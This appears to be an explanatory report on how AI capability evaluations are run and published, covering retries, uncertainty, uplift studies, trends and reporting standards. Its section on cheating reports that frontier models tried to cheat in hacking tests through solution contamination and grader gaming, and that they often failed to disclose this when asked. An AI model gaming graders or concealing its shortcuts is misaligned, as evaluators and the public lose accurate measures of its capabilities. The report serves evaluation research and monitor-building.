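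Researchers can also use public evaluations to study how a test works. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work. If the same is true of virology or hacking, evaluators can't rely on experts alone to decide which tasks mark a dangerous level of ability.

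Models also averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their results were more consistent between attempts on one set than on the other. This matters for misuse because an attacker can retry. Retrying won't help if a model always fails the same 17% of tasks, but a model with a 17% chance of failing any task will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 99.5% of the time. Both models score 83%, so researchers can tell them apart only if evaluators publish the result of every attempt.

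Evaluators often publish much less. NIST notes that some reports of test results leave out even error bars. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI includes 95% confidence intervals, so readers can see how uncertain the model's scores on browser attacks are. They would still need the results for each flaw to analyse the scores differently.

Better statistics could save money too. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a method that used five attempts per task to produce estimates close to those from 80. Among other quantities, the method estimates the chance that a model succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

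Adding tasks is a less reliable solution. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that it won't always fix a ranking of AI agents. For example, if one agent outranks another because it has better supporting software, a larger test may measure each combination of model and software more precisely without showing which model is better.

### Cheating, and why run records matter

All these calculations assume that a recorded success is genuine. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a task's goal by a shortcut that breaks the task's rules or goes outside its scope. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had examined for this behaviour had tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests without being prompted to.

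The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, which would be 67 runs. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and how often models cheated, and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

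In 2025, CAISI searched its own older records for cheating. In their report on the search, Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where a model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing what the task was meant to test. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of known software flaws.

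CAISI's percentages cover only cheating that worked, while AISI's cover attempts, so they don't show that cheating became many times more common. Both sets of figures are lower bounds. Correcting a 0.3% error would hardly change a model's score, but correcting an error of 4.8 percentage points would lower a score of 52% to about 47%, which could move it below a threshold.

Evaluators can't find the cheating by asking the models. When AISI asked, the models' answers didn't reliably disclose it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI searched the records with another language model, after checking that model against examples people had found by hand. It may still miss cases.

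AISI says its staff manually review the transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Readers can't check this without the run records. Academics could also use the records to build better monitors, particularly if AISI released the examples it has already labelled. A university that wants to develop a monitor now usually has to generate its own records first.

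*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends keeping a record of a test's inputs, everything the agent does, and the outputs. The record should also include what the grader received, the rubric it used and its decision. Without these details, outsiders would have trouble spotting an agent that had fooled the grader.

Publishing full records of the hardest hacking tests would be a mistake because the records may contain working attacks. Evaluators could publish full records for old public tests such as Cybench, where most of the harm from disclosure has already happened. For newer tests, they could publish whether each run succeeded and whether reviewers suspected cheating, and let vetted researchers read the full records.

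AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both models out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. Academics who received AISI's files wouldn't have full access to that reasoning either.

### Does a high score predict harm?

A test can have reliable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers can ask security specialists to judge how closely each practice server resembles a real firm's, then check whether scores on the more realistic servers better predict how much a model helps an amateur. For this they need the tasks and each specialist's judgments, because an average would hide disagreement.

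Researchers can't wait for real attacks to provide the data, so the best available comparison for test scores is usually an uplift study, and these are scarce. If researchers had uplift results for only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 between test scores and uplift could plausibly be due to chance (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

A recent reanalysis shows how much academic researchers can learn from the records of one study. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial of tasks related to producing a virus. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Some people took this as evidence that the main obstacle was practical skill, which is hard to learn from text.

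In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before doing the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right materials, and 12 of them finished the task, which suggests a 21% success rate for the practical step.

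But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people had used the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt, so the success rate for the practical step could have been as high as 41%. With so few people, the 95% interval is still wide, from about 26% to 59%, and those who planned correctly may have been more able to begin with.

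The reanalysis found that models had often given bad advice, which the published success rates alone could not have shown. 2026 models no longer make some of these mistakes, so the original result is less reassuring about newer models than it first appeared. Practical skill may still be an obstacle, but better advice could help more people reach the stage where they need it.

### Following progress over time

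To measure a trend, researchers need the same test run on many models under the same conditions. Academics would need the scores behind AISI's published trends to test other explanations for them.

Test conditions can change how fast models appear to improve. Suppose an older model scores 30% and a newer one 40% when each has a small computing budget, but 35% and 65% when each has a larger one. Progress looks three times as fast with the larger budget. Researchers could report both trends, but only if evaluators had run both models with both budgets.

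Developers eventually withdraw older closed models, and then outside researchers can no longer run new tests on them. Evaluators could reduce this problem by testing each major model on the same small set of tasks while it is available and keeping the results. Open-weight models are easier to study because researchers can run any missing tests later.

### Shared standards

Researchers can compare evaluations more easily if everyone reports them in a similar way. The STREAM standard gives developers a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) uses public documents to apply it to three unusually detailed reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a report can satisfy the checklist without giving outsiders the tasks or the run records, so STREAM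 is more useful for criticising a test than for repeating it.

The network of government institutes, whose ten members also include Australia, Canada, France, Singapore and South Korea, recommends more of what researchers need to repeat a test. Besides full logs, it recommends several attempts at each task, a measure of uncertainty with every result, and clear version numbers so that nobody confuses scores from two editions of a test. It also recommends preregistration, in which researchers settle their methods before testing. A university with little funding may not be able to do all of this, and the network acknowledges that it doesn't yet know which practices such evaluators should prioritize.

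Canada has published advice for AI evaluators in a series with bodies from the EU, France and Singapore. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state what an evaluation is for and the context in which people should use its results. This would discourage a company from presenting a quick screening test as proof of safety.

The network's guidance doesn't cover uplift studies. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these studies and suggested shared task collections and version-tracking software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines, adapted from fields such as medicine and economics, that emphasise transparency and repeatability.

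NIST is accepting comments on its draft guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded to an earlier draft, on automated tests, by offering research on the reliability of AI agents. Researchers could now ask NIST to recommend releasing anonymised records from uplift studies, because the Active Site reanalysis depended on such records.

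### What openness would not fix

Of the barriers researchers face, publication would reduce computing costs the most. AISI reported that each attempt at The Last Ones with the Claude Opus models cost about $85. At that price, 42 attempts with each of ten models would cost about $35,700. If AISI published the result of every attempt, hundreds of researchers could analyse them for almost nothing. They would still have to pay to try a different prompt or a larger budget, but this would cost less with cheap open-weight models. For example, 42 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $50.

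**Access to models** is a harder problem. A university could download a published cyber range, but most academics, unlike AISI, can't get a closed model's filters switched off. Even with the kind of software that CAISI and OpenMined are studying, they would still need the developer's agreement, and a published test gives the developer no reason to cooperate.

Making evaluations public can't remove biosecurity restrictions, which exist to keep dangerous material from becoming public. Test makers can give vetted academics access to restricted questions, or let them submit a model to a protected testing service like NIST's. A university that wanted to run an uplift study with real biological materials would also need trained supervisors, a suitable laboratory and approval from its safety and ethics committees.

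**Publication delays** would shrink but not disappear. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial came out in November 2026, more than a year after the release of the models it studied. Researchers could have published it sooner with earlier access to the transcripts. But even with open data, recruiting volunteers and running an eight-week trial takes months, and developers may release several models in that time. Researchers could keep the tasks, staff and approvals in place between trials and repeat a smaller version of the trial with each major model. The results would be less precise but would be available while people were still using the model.
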